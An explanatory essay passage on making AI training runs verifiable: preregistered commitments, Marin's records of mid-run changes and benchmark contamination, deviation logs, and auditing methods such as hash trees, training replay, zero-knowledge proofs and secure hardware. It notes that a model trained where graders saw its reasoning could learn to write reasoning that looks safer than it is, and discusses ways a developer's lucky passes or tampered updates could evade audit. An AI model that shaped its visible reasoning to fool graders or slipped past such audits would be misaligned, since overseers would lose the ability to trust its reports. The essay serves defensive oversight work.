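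The reviewers and the developer could also agree on what the developer could claim from each result. If fewer than 10% of the model's choices were harmful, the developer could make its alignment claim; otherwise, it would publish the percentage without the claim.

A delay of several months would be expensive, but reviewers could review the pretraining plan first and the fine-tuning plan during pretraining. Chambers and Tzavella suggest something similar for fast-moving laboratory work, with reviewers observing a project and extending their acceptance as each step is settled. This would suit developers like the K2 Team, which chose its last training examples after testing the model. However, reviewers would see interim results and could start favoring changes that make the model look good.

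Journals normally require reviewers to accept a psychology article even if they discover late that the method was flawed. That rule would be dangerous for AI models. Acceptance in principle should guarantee only that a model's results become public, and a serious flaw should still count against the alignment claim and the model's release.

The developer itself would also have to promise to publish the planned test results, good or bad. A journal can make that promise to researchers and give them the publication they want, but reviewers of a training run have no equivalent reward to offer. The developer would still have a commercial reason to regret a bad result, so its promise would reduce temptation less than a journal's does.

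Reporting is hardest when the developer never releases the model, because there may be no system card. Journals have a partial answer. The *Registered Report Guidelines* of PLS, a Cambridge University Press journal, say that authors who withdraw after acceptance agree to let the journal publish a short summary of the study as a "Withdrawn Registration". A developer could publish a similar notice for an abandoned model, identifying the commitment and explaining how far training got, what the planned tests showed and why the project stopped.

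If the invented developer trained five models and released only the one that passed, readers would know from four such notices to expect some luck in the released model's score. If the developer didn't want competitors to learn about its failures, it could publish only the number of abandoned runs and show the details to the reviewers. It could avoid publishing a notice by never officially abandoning a run, so each commitment should include a date by which the developer must report either results or a withdrawal.

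## Changes and unnoticed errors during a training run

A large training run takes weeks or months, and developers often change their plans along the way. They also make mistakes that nobody notices until much later. Both can make the finished model differ from the one the developer committed to train.

Few developers publish enough for outsiders to see how often plans change or errors go unnoticed during a training run. Marin, an open project that David Hall and Percy Liang started at Stanford in 2024, is an exception. It posts plans for its experiments publicly before running them and has published frank accounts of what went wrong.

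### A run with no fixed plan

Marin's first model had 8 billion parameters. The team began with the best recipe it had and expected to change it. In its retrospective on the run, Marin describes five phases, none of them planned. The team got access to better hardware, then began to run out of its main web dataset, and later found that it had time to keep training.

The original mix was 92.6% web text, and the rest was code and mathematical writing. The team used it for about 3.8 trillion of the 12.75 trillion tokens, so a commitment to that mix would have described less than a third of the run. The team also couldn't have named all of its later sources at the start, because some of them didn't exist yet.

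The team didn't notice some errors for a while. For about the first 2.7 trillion tokens, the model used a setting for tracking word positions from an older design. The team also meant to test a running average of the model's recent versions, but at first got the averaging backward.

Marin wrote the retrospective after the run and warns that it may contain small inaccuracies. It seems to contain one, since the batch size (the amount of text the model processes before each update) increases by 50% in the summary but triples in the detailed account. The slip is harmless, but it illustrates why a record made at the time is better than one reconstructed later, even by people trying to be honest.

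### The 32B run

Marin's next large model had 32 billion parameters and reused much of the first recipe. The team published the starting share of each of its nine data sources to a hundredth of a percent, so outsiders can compare what followed with a precise baseline. In its retrospective on this run, Marin measures progress in steps. Each step is one update to the model, made after about 32 million tokens.

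| Steps | What the team did | Change to the data mix |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 80,000 | Trained with the original architecture and added several safeguards against instability | None |
| 80,000 | Tried two repairs that failed, then changed the architecture | None |
| 160,000 to 192,000, first attempt | Ran a final phase with more high-quality text, then discarded it | New sources added |
| 160,000 to 192,000, second attempt | Repeated the final phase with a better shuffle | Different math data |
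| About 174,000, during the second attempt | Continued the final phase | Educational Python code added |

Early in the run, the 32B model's *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, kept jumping up when it should have been falling. Around step 56,400 the team put a tighter limit on the signal that drives each update, and around step 72,200 it also limited the size of the updates themselves. It then accidentally switched off the second limit for a few thousand steps, which may have made the instability worse.

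By step 80,000 the team could no longer control the spikes. It tried rebuilding the internal state of the optimizer, the program that calculates each update, and then tried a different optimizer. Both attempts helped only briefly. The team then kept the weights it had already trained and added QK-Norm, which limits the size of the numbers the model uses to calculate how much attention to give each earlier word. The loss recovered after about 10 billion more tokens, and the spikes stopped.

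Keeping the original architecture would probably have ruined the run. A data commitment need not have prevented these repairs, since the data mix stayed the same throughout. An auditor would still want to know about the repairs, because a different architecture might learn different things from the same data.

### Test questions in a cached copy

In the final phase of training, usually called a cooldown, the developer gradually shrinks the updates, often while training on better data. Marin's first cooldown for the 32B model produced good results on most tests, but on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems, the model scored about 22 points below the weakest model in the comparison.

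The cause was that the model had trained on GSM8K's test questions, which were in a file inside a bundle of math data. The team had corrected its code to leave that file out, but training used a copy of the dataset that the computing cluster had stored before the correction. An outsider who read the corrected code would have wrongly concluded that the model had not trained on the test questions.

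Training on test questions usually raises a model's score, but here it lowered the score because the formatting differed. The standard version of the test marks each calculation with special tags, and the version in the training data had none. The model had learned the untagged text so well that it did worse when the tags were present. When the team used a prompt without them, the model did much better.

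If the formats had matched, the model would probably have scored suspiciously well instead of badly, and the team might have had less reason to investigate. A similar error in alignment data could be even easier to miss. If some of the invented developer's 4,000 test scenarios slipped into its synthetic documents, the model would choose the harmful action less often, which is the result the developer hoped for.

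To catch an error like Marin's, a commitment would have to include fingerprints of the files that the training program reads, not only the code that is supposed to produce them. The fingerprints alone would not prove that the run used those files.

The first cooldown also exposed a fault in how Marin shuffled its data. Near step 190,000, the loss on training data shifted abruptly, as if the team had changed the mix, while the loss on separate validation data stayed steady. The program read each dataset by jumping ahead a fixed distance and wrapping around at the end:

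p(x) = (ax + b) mod N

Here N is the number of items, x is the place in the reading order, p(x) is the item read, and a and b are fixed whole numbers. If a and N have no common factor, the program reads every item exactly once, but the order can still be far from random. Suppose a dataset has 50 prose documents followed by 50 math documents, with a = 3 and b = 0. The program reads 17 prose documents in a row and then 17 math documents.

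This fault didn't affect each dataset's share of the training data, which Marin's software held constant. A developer could therefore follow a weighting commitment and still feed the model its data in an unintended order. If order matters, the commitment has to include the shuffling method and its random seed.

### The second cooldown

The team restarted from step 160,000 with a better shuffle and different math data. It describes the new data as a "cleaner math mix", but the published shares show that dedicated math datasets also grew from about 5% of the mix to about 15%. A log entry that recorded only the removal of contaminated data would have left out most of that change. Around step 174,000, the team added the Python code and reduced the other high-quality sources to make room. Its table of the mix doesn't include the Python data, so readers of the retrospective can't tell what share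 of the mix was Python.

| Test | First cooldown | Second cooldown |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (math) | 54.7 | 69.1 |
| MATH (harder math) | 10.4 | 15.3 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 29.3 | 42.7 |
| Average of 19 tests | 63.0 | 65.2 |

The second version was clearly better at math and coding. But the team had changed the shuffle, the math data and the code data together, so the scores can't show how much each change helped. The team had also seen the first version's weak math results before it chose the new data. Choosing data this way is sensible for building a useful model, but it makes the improvement weaker evidence for the recipe than a result predicted in advance.

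Marin reports that the finished model was trained on 6.4 trillion tokens, a count that excludes the nearly 1.1 trillion used in the discarded cooldown. It reports the scores from both attempts, so readers can see that it picked the better of the two. A company that published only the final model and its token count would hide that choice without saying anything false.

Other people can reconstruct these changes from Marin's records. According to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), the project logs the settings, code versions, datasets and metrics for every step of its experiments. But the cached file shows that a log can miss errors in anything it doesn't measure. A dataset's name and code version can both be correct while the stored files are out of date.

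### Better preparation for the data

Marin has since built a more formal data pipeline. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how Marin prepared data for its latest large run. It began with 152 open datasets, removed duplicates, and then deleted any document that shared 13 consecutive words with a benchmark. That last step removed 13.66 billion tokens. The rule is easy to state in advance and to check, although it could miss a paraphrased test question.

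The pipeline sorts the remaining documents into 40 topics and five levels of quality, which makes 200 groups. The team ran more than 1,000 small training experiments with different weights for these groups, then used the results to predict which weights would do best on benchmarks. A developer that worked this way could commit to exact weights before the main run, but it should also disclose all the weights it tried in the small experiments.

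Marin records a specific version of each dataset where it can, but it doesn't republish the data. If the owner removes documents, anyone who downloads the dataset later will get fewer than Marin did. Held accepts this loss of reproducibility so that creators keep control of their work.

A single fingerprint of a whole dataset will no longer match if even one document is missing, so an honest developer could appear to an auditor to have broken its commitment. With a separate fingerprint for each document, the auditor could see that the rest were unchanged. The auditor could also check the developer's own copy, if the developer was still allowed to keep it.

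### Predicting a run's result

More recently, Marin has tried to predict how its large runs will turn out. Before training a model with 129 billion parameters in spring 2026, it preregistered a loss of 2.252, as reported by Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*. The loss is

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

where N is the number of tokens in the text and each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2.252 corresponds to a typical probability of about 10.5%. The run landed within 1% of the prediction, according to Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, so the final loss was between about 2.23 and 2.27.

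The successful prediction is impressive because it could easily have failed. But the loss measures how well a model predicts words, averaged over a huge amount of ordinary text, and models with nearly the same loss could still differ in whether they deceive their users. Nobody seems to have a comparable method for predicting from small runs how often a large model will make harmful choices.

In August 2026, Marin began its largest run, a model with 535 billion parameters. It planned to train on 18 trillion tokens, including scientific text, code and records of models acting as agents. Hall writes that the team documented the architecture, the data and the predicted loss on GitHub, and that outsiders could follow the run live. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) explains that the prediction was for a standard benchmark called Paloma and was based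 on runs 300 times smaller. It adds that the prediction was a lower bound on performance because the team would keep improving the model during training.

A lower bound can still fail, but only if the model does worse than predicted. If the model did much better, readers couldn't tell whether the original recipe was better than expected or the later changes had helped. A commitment that allowed any improvement would have the same weakness, because it would show where the developer started but little about how the final model came about.

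The team finished pretraining on 5 November, nearly four weeks before the planned date of 1 December, and intends to use the model as a base for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) includes a chart that marks an update to the data mix, a second phase of the mix, a change in how the hardware divided the work, and two increases in the length of text the model could handle. The chart alone doesn't establish which data changes were planned, although "phase 2" sounds planned and "update" sounds like a revision. A reader would have to check what the team had written down before it started.

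Changes to the data can also make a forecast harder to judge. Dial notes that the training loss of Snowball, a smaller Marin model, isn't directly comparable with that of the 129-billion-parameter model, because Snowball saw more code, which is easier to predict. A fixed benchmark avoids that problem but not others. During the first cooldown of the 8B model, the loss on one part of Paloma rose sharply even though the model did well on other tests. The team suspected that the new training data was formatted differently from the benchmark.

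Dial worried most about problems that nobody had thought of. In the month before launch, the team used the hardware as much as possible and checked many charts by hand, looking for anything unexpected. It found, for example, a numerical error that appeared in roughly one run in ten, at about one step in 10,000. No plan could have listed this error in advance, and a short trial run would probably have missed it.

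### After pretraining

Decisions about the later stages of training are harder to commit to in advance. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) compares pretraining to a marathon and post-training to a hedge maze. Feuer's team made more than 100 post-trained versions of Snowball and recorded the data, code and design decisions behind each one. The released version descends from 14 models, linked by fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and merging. Most of these versions got worse on at least some of the tests.

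The team couldn't have drawn that family tree before training began. It could have committed in advance to the tests it would use to choose between versions, and it did publish an evaluation policy that is meant to let anyone audit its claims. The full tree also helps readers allow for some luck when a team has chosen one model out of a hundred. Marin mainly measured ability, but a developer that chose between versions by their alignment scores would face the same issue.

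### When graders saw the reasoning

The invented developer promised to hide its model's reasoning from the graders during reinforcement learning. Anthropic and OpenAI both tried to do this and later found that graders had seen the reasoning during part of training. For three Claude models, graders saw the reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, each of which is one attempt at a task.

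People read a model's reasoning partly to look for signs of bad intentions. A model that has learned to write reasoning that graders like could look safer than it is, so the error weakens one of the main ways of checking for other problems.

The 8% figure doesn't measure how much the models were affected. A program that only compares a final number with the right answer would ignore the reasoning even if it received it, but a model that grades an essay-like response against a rubric might be swayed by the reasoning. Small amounts of training can matter. Baines and colleagues reversed a model's behavior by changing 2% of its fine-tuning examples, though they changed those examples deliberately and all in the same direction. An auditor would need to know which graders saw the reasoning and whether it affected their scores.

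As with Marin's cached file, the developers had the right rule, but their software didn't implement it. If either company had published a commitment never to show reasoning to graders, it would have broken that commitment unintentionally. Outsiders would have had little chance of discovering this themselves. Marin's code and logs are open, but outsiders normally can't see what Anthropic's and OpenAI's graders receive.

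A developer could test for this kind of leak by inserting a random string into the reasoning in some practice episodes and searching everything the graders received for that string. If the string turned up, the reasoning was reaching the graders. The developer would have to run the test on every type of task, since a fault in one environment might not appear in others, and repeat it whenever the software changed.

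### What a deviation log would record

A *deviation log* is a dated list of every departure from a commitment and the reason for each. It should distinguish three kinds of event. A planned contingency is a change that the commitment itself allowed if some condition arose. A disclosed amendment is a deliberate change that the commitment didn't provide for. An unnoticed departure is an error that the developer discovers only afterward.

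Suppose the invented developer also committed to a contingency rule that if a source's owner withdraws documents, the developer will replace them with random repeats from the same source, up to 1% of that source. The log might then contain these entries.

| | Planned contingency | Disclosed amendment | Unnoticed departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | The developer replaced 30 million withdrawn tokens of reference works, or 0.2% of the source | The developer loosened the filter's cutoff from 0.8 to 0.95 | Graders saw the model's reasoning in 6% of episodes |
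| When | Day 12 | Day 40, halfway through pretraining | From the first day of reinforcement learning until its end; discovered seven weeks later |
| Reason | The rule on withdrawn documents | Disappointing science scores | A default setting in new software |
| Results seen beforehand | None that affected the decision | Science scores and two early alignment scores | Not applicable |
| Effect on the commitment | Kept | Filtering decision changed for half the run | Promise about graders broken |
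| What the developer does next | Nothing further | Reports how many more unwanted documents got through | Identifies the affected graders and qualifies its claim |

The planned contingency belongs in the log even though the developer kept its commitment, because an auditor who found the repeated documents would otherwise have to guess where they came from. A good contingency rule names the condition, the response and a limit, since a vague rule such as "We may adjust the data if necessary" would permit almost anything.

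Contingency rules also answer part of Rubin's objection that nobody can calculate the risk of error once researchers are free to depart from a plan. If a rule fixes the response in advance, readers can include it in the calculation. They should look closely at any rule that depends on alignment scores. Imagine that the developer's recipe has a 16% chance of passing its alignment test by luck, and a rule lets it retrain and test again after a failure. If the two attempts are independent, the chance of passing at least once is

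1 − 0.84² ≈ 29%

The developer could follow this rule to the letter and still make a lucky pass nearly twice as likely.

The developer should write the entry for an amendment before the change takes effect and state which results it had already seen. In the earlier invented figures, moving the cutoff to 0.95 let through another 3,000 unwanted documents per million. A reader might accept that in exchange for better science writing. But if the developer had also loosened the filter because it saw that the model's alignment score was comfortably low, the reader would want to know that too.

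For a departure that went unnoticed at first, the log needs two dates, when it began and when somebody found it. The log can't include errors that nobody has found, so a log with no such entries is weak evidence that none occurred. Marin's two retrospectives describe several accidental errors in runs that outsiders could watch. A larger company with more complicated software has very likely made some too.

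Developers might also be tempted to misclassify events in the log to look better, for example by recording a deliberate change as a software error or a convenient one as a planned contingency. Records of who approved each change, like those in the *Audit Trails* proposal, would make this harder. So would keeping the original commitment unaltered beside the log, so that readers can compare the two.

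### Would commitments freeze training?

Developers could reasonably object that they need to be able to change their data during a run. Marin's 8B model would have been much worse if the team had stopped when its first dataset ran low, and the data for the first 32B cooldown contained test questions that the team needed to remove. Marin concluded from these runs that mid-run changes can work well. It expects its first model at each new scale to need them often, and frontier developers are nearly always working at a new scale.

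A strict commitment could make a model less safe. Suppose a developer discovers halfway through a run that its filter misses a category of harmful text. If any change to the plan would look like a broken promise, the developer may prefer to leave the filter alone, or to fix it without disclosing the change.

The usual reply is that clinical trials also allow declared amendments, and COMPare's researchers objected only to undeclared ones. Under the same rule, a data commitment would let a developer change its data at any time, provided it recorded the change. Marin has shown that a team can record such changes in public and still train large models, although Marin is a nonprofit and doesn't have to protect commercial secrets.

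Unlike blinded trial researchers, a developer usually knows its scores when it amends a plan. If it changes the data after a bad alignment score and the next score is better, disclosure lets readers see what happened, but the result is still less convincing than a success under the original plan. An outside group could mostly prevent this problem by withholding the test from the developer until training ends.

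The number of amendments also matters. A developer that replaced its data mix three times, as Marin did with its 8B model, would have a valuable history of the run but could hardly claim to have followed a plan. With one or two amendments, outsiders could still rely on the decisions that stayed fixed. The hypothetical developer could truthfully say that it kept its promise about synthetic documents, changed its filter halfway through, and broke its promise about graders by mistake.

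## Checking that the run followed the commitment

Outsiders would have only the developer's word for that account. To confirm it, an auditor would have to establish that the developer hadn't rewritten the plan, that the run used the planned data, and that the released model came from that run. Cheap, well-tested tools can show that a plan hasn't changed. Showing that a finished model came from the plan is much harder, although researchers have made progress on it since 2023.

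### Fingerprints and timestamps

A cryptographic *hash function* turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, which serves as the file's fingerprint. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing even one comma gives a completely different one. Sealed commitments rely on the fact that nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

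A fingerprint hides a long document well, but the text of a short one can be guessed. If the hypothetical developer published the fingerprint of the words "cutoff 0.8", a competitor could hash "cutoff 0.7", "cutoff 0.8" and other values until one matched. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to the text before hashing it, and revealing the number when it reveals the text.

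With a single fingerprint of a whole dataset, an auditor would need all the data to check any of it. A *hash tree* (or Merkle tree) avoids this. The developer hashes each document, joins the fingerprints in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one fingerprint, the root, is left, which it then publishes.

Suppose the dataset has eight documents and the auditor wants to check document 3. The developer hands over that document and three fingerprints: one for document 4, one for the pair 1–2, and one for the group 5–8. The auditor then works up the tree:

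1. Hash document 3.
2. Join the result with the fingerprint of document 4 and hash again, which gives the fingerprint of the pair 3–4.
3. Join that with the fingerprint of the pair 1–2 and hash, which gives the group 1–4.
4. Join that with the fingerprint of the group 5–8, hash, and compare the result with the published root.

If they match, document 3 was in the dataset when the developer published the root. The auditor doesn't have to read the other seven documents. Doubling the dataset adds one fingerprint to the check, so for half a billion documents the developer would hand over 29 fingerprints, which take up less than a kilobyte.

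Neither a fingerprint nor a root reliably shows when it was created. Gracia (2026) used a public timestamp to date the fingerprints in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, a study of how often mistakes that institutions have officially corrected, for example in EU laws, survive in public training datasets. Before each step, Gracia wrote down the question, the measures and some predictions, hashed this plan and the scripts with SHA-256, and recorded the fingerprints in the Bitcoin blockchain, a public ledger that is extremely hard to rewrite. The ledger shows that each plan existed by the time of a particular block.

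For three of the steps, the Bitcoin block that timestamped the plan came 5 to 22 minutes after the first results. The delay may be innocent, since Bitcoin adds a block only about every ten minutes, but for those steps the only evidence that the plan came first is Gracia's own logs. Gracia disclosed this in a table of deviations, along with a search rule that changed after a failed check and never got a new timestamp. An AI developer could avoid the problem by waiting for the block before training, since half an hour is short compared with a run that takes weeks.

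A timestamp on the plan shows only that the plan existed by that date. It doesn't show when training began or whether training followed the plan.

### Tying a dataset to a model

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes the problem of *proof of training data*, in which a developer has to convince an auditor that a particular dataset produced a particular set of weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The auditor could repeat the whole training run, but a government that did this for every developer would need as much computing power as all of them combined.

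Instead, the developer gives the auditor a *training transcript*, which contains the data in order, the code, the settings and the checkpoints saved along the way. The auditor picks a stretch between two checkpoints, retrains the model from the first, and sees whether it arrives at the second. It won't arrive exactly. As Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, explain, computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and graphics chips don't always use the same order. The auditor therefore measures the error relative to how far the model moved:

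error = 2‖R − W‖ / (‖R − V‖ + ‖W − V‖)

Here V is the starting checkpoint, W is the next checkpoint the developer reported, R is the auditor's retrained version, and ‖ ‖ is the distance between two sets of weights. A small error is consistent with honest training.

Retraining alone doesn't rule out that the developer put together an innocent-looking dataset afterward to fit the finished model. Choi and colleagues guard against this by having the developer calculate the run's random seed from the dataset:

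seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r)

H is the hash function, the d's are the documents, and r is a number the developer chooses. Changing one bit of one document changes the seed, which scrambles the order of the training data. If the checkpoints fit the order that this seed produces, the developer must have settled on the dataset before training on it. A timestamp does not link the dataset to the run in this way. A developer that adds data in stages can calculate a new seed for each stage.

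Choi and colleagues also found a cheap way to test every stretch of a run. A model briefly overfits to whatever it has just read, so it predicts those documents a little better than similar ones it hasn't seen. The auditor can calculate

memorization = average loss on held-out documents − loss on this document

for a sample of documents at each checkpoint. Memorization should peak right after the stretch in which the developer says it used the document, then fade. It did so in a 124-million-parameter model that the researchers trained on about 8.8 billion tokens, and in published checkpoints of models with up to a billion parameters. Testing 1% of the documents adds about 1.3% to the computing cost of the original run. The test exposed made-up checkpoints and also picked up fairly small omissions of data.

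Testing the model on individual documents can't detect data left out of the commitment, because the auditor doesn't know which documents to test. Retraining part of the run can, but only if the auditor picks a stretch where data was added, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest addition in a few places would go undetected. The test's signal also seems weaker near the end of training, where developers often put their most carefully chosen data. The protocol doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because nobody can hash data that the model hasn't produced yet. The auditor also needs suitable hardware and must be allowed to see the data, the weights and the code.

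### A record of every update

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, shift most of this work to the developer. Their software runs alongside the training program and builds a record that an auditor can check without rerunning anything. It works like this:

1. At the start, it records fingerprints of the initial weights and of the program that performs each update, together with a single-use number for the run.
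2. Before every update, it fingerprints the weights, the internal state of the optimizer, and the batch of data.
3. After the update, it fingerprints the new weights and optimizer state.
4. It uses the fingerprints to make a random draw, which decides whether to replay the update. In the main tests it replayed 1% of updates.
5. If the draw selects the update, the software performs it again from the saved state and compares the results.
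6. It signs the entry with a key that it never reuses, and includes a hash of the previous entry so that nobody can remove or reorder entries unnoticed.

The random draw comes after the fingerprints so that a developer can't behave honestly only in the updates it knows the software will replay.

After every update, the software summarizes the weights by multiplying them by a fixed set of vectors and hashing the much smaller result, because fingerprinting every weight in full would be slow. Liu and Sharma prove that a tampered update that leaves this summary unchanged must alter a great many weights, which makes a replay more likely to expose it. At the end of training, the auditor calculates the same summary for the released model and looks for it in the record. Checking the record takes a single ordinary processor core.

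The record also allows an auditor to look up particular passages. For every window of L consecutive tokens in a batch, the software calculates

h = (t₁aᴸ⁻¹ + t₂aᴸ⁻² + … + t_L) mod p

where the t's are the tokens written as numbers, a is a fixed number and p is a large prime. Sliding the window along by one token takes very little extra arithmetic. An *inclusion query* checks whether a passage was part of the training data, and an *exclusion query* checks that it wasn't. With the invented developer's 4,000 test scenarios, an auditor could search for each one. Because the software hashes the batches that training really uses, such a search could also find a mistake like Marin's cached test questions. It would miss a paraphrase.

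Keeping the training data private limits these queries somewhat. Liu and Sharma say their system can expose undeclared data even if the developer releases only the model's weights, but that it protects against false claims of having withheld something only if the training data is also open.

The system was tested on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, using tampering that altered weights or swapped, added or removed training text. It caught the tampering about as often as the theory behind it predicted. Training the 2-billion-parameter model on two chips took at most 1.19 times as long with the system as without it, and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. At that rate, a 30-day run would take up to 36 days. Frontier models are far larger and train on thousands of chips, and nobody has published a test at that scale.

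The guarantees also assume that the hashes and signatures are secure, that the random draws are unpredictable, and that the auditor allows one attempt per single-use number and treats an abandoned run as a failure. The assumption that seems hardest to accept is that the developer, who controls the computers, the training script and the data, cannot tamper with the part of the recording software that signs the record. Liu and Sharma protect that part by obfuscation, scrambling the program so that its secrets are hard to extract. They describe this as an engineering assumption. Their formal proof assumes a stronger, cryptographic link, which they gave up in practice for speed.

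Obfuscation may be good enough for Liu and Sharma's public leaderboard of research models. But a large AI company would have expert engineers and plenty of time to study the program, so its auditor should want something stronger.

### How much random replay would catch

Call an update false if its recorded result doesn't follow from the recorded data. If the software replays each update with probability p, and k updates are false, the chance of catching at least one is

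1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| False updates | Replaying 0.1% of updates | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 300 | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The formula doesn't include the length of the run, so 300 false updates are as likely to be caught in a long run as in a short one. Suppose the invented developer's 500-billion-token run uses 4 million tokens per update, for a total of 125,000 updates. Then 300 false updates would cover 1.2 billion tokens, or 0.24% of the run. If the developer had secretly replaced its synthetic documents throughout the run, nearly every update would be false and the replays would almost certainly reveal it.

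Ten false updates would make up 0.008% of the run, and a 1% replay rate would miss all ten nine times out of ten. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one, the software would have to replay about 26% of all updates, which would make training take much more compute. Fine-tuning is easier to check because it may take only a few hundred updates. The developer could replay every one, and probably should, because a small amount of data can change a model's behavior at that stage.

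An abandoned run has to count as a failure, because a developer that could quietly start again would eventually get a record in which no replay landed on a false update. Liu and Sharma estimate that this would take about 100 full training runs at a 1% replay rate, which they consider impractical. But the expected number of runs is 1/(1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the replay rate and k is the number of false updates. At the same 1% rate, it is about 20 for 300 false updates and about 1.1 for ten. Someone outside the company therefore has to issue the single-use numbers and keep track of them.

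A successful replay also doesn't show that the developer trained on the data it committed to. If the developer trains on a batch from outside its commitment and records that batch accurately, every replay will succeed. The auditor still has to compare the recorded batches with the hash tree that the developer published beforehand.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone show an auditor that they performed a calculation correctly without revealing the private numbers it used. In *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) describe the aim for training as proving that a developer trained a model correctly on a committed dataset while revealing nothing else about the model or the dataset. The auditor would no longer have to rely on spot checks or trust the developer not to tamper with the recording software.

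Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain the main steps. The developer writes the calculation as a large set of equations, commits to every intermediate value, and then proves that the values satisfy the equations. Much of training consists of adding up products, and the *sumcheck* technique can reduce a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms to n short rounds of questions, or about 30 rounds for a billion terms. Because the auditor's questions are random, a developer with a wrong total would almost certainly be caught.

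Checking such a proof is quick, but producing one is very slow. The system in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) took 22 minutes to prove one update of a model with 10 million parameters. The auditor could check the proof in about a tenth of a second, however many updates it covered.

More recent systems can handle larger models if training changes only a small add-on to the model. Xia and colleagues report that proving each update takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the update itself. At that speed, proving 500 updates would take between 17 and 35 hours on one chip, which a company could manage. Proving 125,000 updates to all the weights of a frontier model this way would be infeasible.

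*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) applies these proofs to something close to a weighting commitment. Its system links each batch to a list of permitted sources and counts how much training draws from each, so a developer could prove it had kept to a quota without showing the documents. Akgül, Borg and colleagues report 17 to 31 seconds per update, but Xia and colleagues list the model's size as not reported, so it's hard to say how well the system would scale.

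These proofs keep the data and the weights private, but usually not the training procedure. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, a 2025 paper, points out that to check the proof, the auditor needs to know this procedure, which companies often treat as a trade secret.

In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose a design that would hide the procedure too and cost far less. Before training, the developer would publish a combined fingerprint of the dataset, the initial weights and a private description of the procedure. During training it would publish fingerprints of intermediate results, while a device belonging to the auditor recorded fingerprints of the traffic between computers. The auditor would then choose steps at random, and the developer would prove only a sample of the numbers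 in each. If 1% of the numbers were wrong, a sample of 4,605 would miss them all with a probability of

0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵ ≈ 10⁻²⁰

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their proposed system would add 2% to 10% to the cost of a $100 million run, mainly because the chips' calculations would have to be exactly repeatable. Nobody has built the system yet, and they think a deployable prototype is about three years away. They list 13 open problems, one of which could force them to redesign the protocol. The design also leaves out reinforcement learning for now.

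### Secure hardware

A *trusted execution environment* is a protected area of a chip that runs a program in encrypted memory, so that in principle even the computer's owner can't read or alter it. When the program starts, the chip measures the software and signs the measurement with a key that traces back to the manufacturer, a process called *attestation*. An auditor can compare the measurement with the training program named in the commitment. Attestation covers only the software, so the program would also have to hash the data files it reads and check them against the published root.

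Confidential computing is the most practical option for large models in terms of speed. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) trained models with about 40 billion parameters on eight Nvidia B200 chips. They found that the protection slowed training by 10% to 13% because the chips had to encrypt the data they exchanged. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, used a single machine, and assumed the protection was secure without testing it.

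According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Nvidia's H100 chips don't protect their own memory or the direct links between chips, though the next generation does. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) has older graphics chips do the heavy calculations and a protected processor recheck a random sample of the results. A protected processor could perhaps also run the recording software for Training Witnesses, so the auditor wouldn't have to rely on obfuscation.

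The auditor would then be trusting the chip's manufacturer and the security of a machine in the developer's building. That may be reasonable for a commercial audit, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that it wouldn't be for an agreement between countries, because a handful of companies own the chip designs.

| Method | Largest published training test | Added cost | What the auditor sees | What the auditor relies on |
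|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training transcript | 124 million parameters, plus existing checkpoints up to 1 billion | About 1.3% of training compute, plus any retraining | Data, weights and code | Statistical tests that a clever developer might evade |
| Training Witnesses | 2 billion parameters | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | Mostly fingerprints | Recording software that the developer can't alter |
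| Zero-knowledge proofs | 13 billion parameters, training only a small add-on | About 1,000 times the original calculation | A proof and usually the training procedure | Cryptography |
| Secure hardware | About 40 billion parameters | 10% to 13% more time | A signed measurement of the software | The manufacturer and the chip's defenses |

Allen and colleagues judge that methods for proving how a developer trained a model are still far from adequate for the most advanced models. For now, an auditor of a frontier model could reasonably ask for a timestamped hash tree, secure hardware for the main run, and full replay of the fine-tuning.

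### What a verified run leaves unchecked

If the auditor confirmed that the hypothetical developer had trained its model on exactly the data it committed to, the auditor could also check the filter by drawing 300 random documents from the hash tree and running the named classifier on them. If 1% of the documents in the dataset scored above the 0.8 cutoff, the sample would include at least one of them 95% of the time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest running this kind of check inside a zero-knowledge proof, so that the auditor wouldn't have to see the documents.

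But a document with a low classifier score can still be harmful. The 3,000 unwanted documents that the filter missed in the earlier example would all pass this check. The hash tree contains only the documents the filter kept, so the auditor would need a second commitment covering the unfiltered collection to find out what the filter removed.

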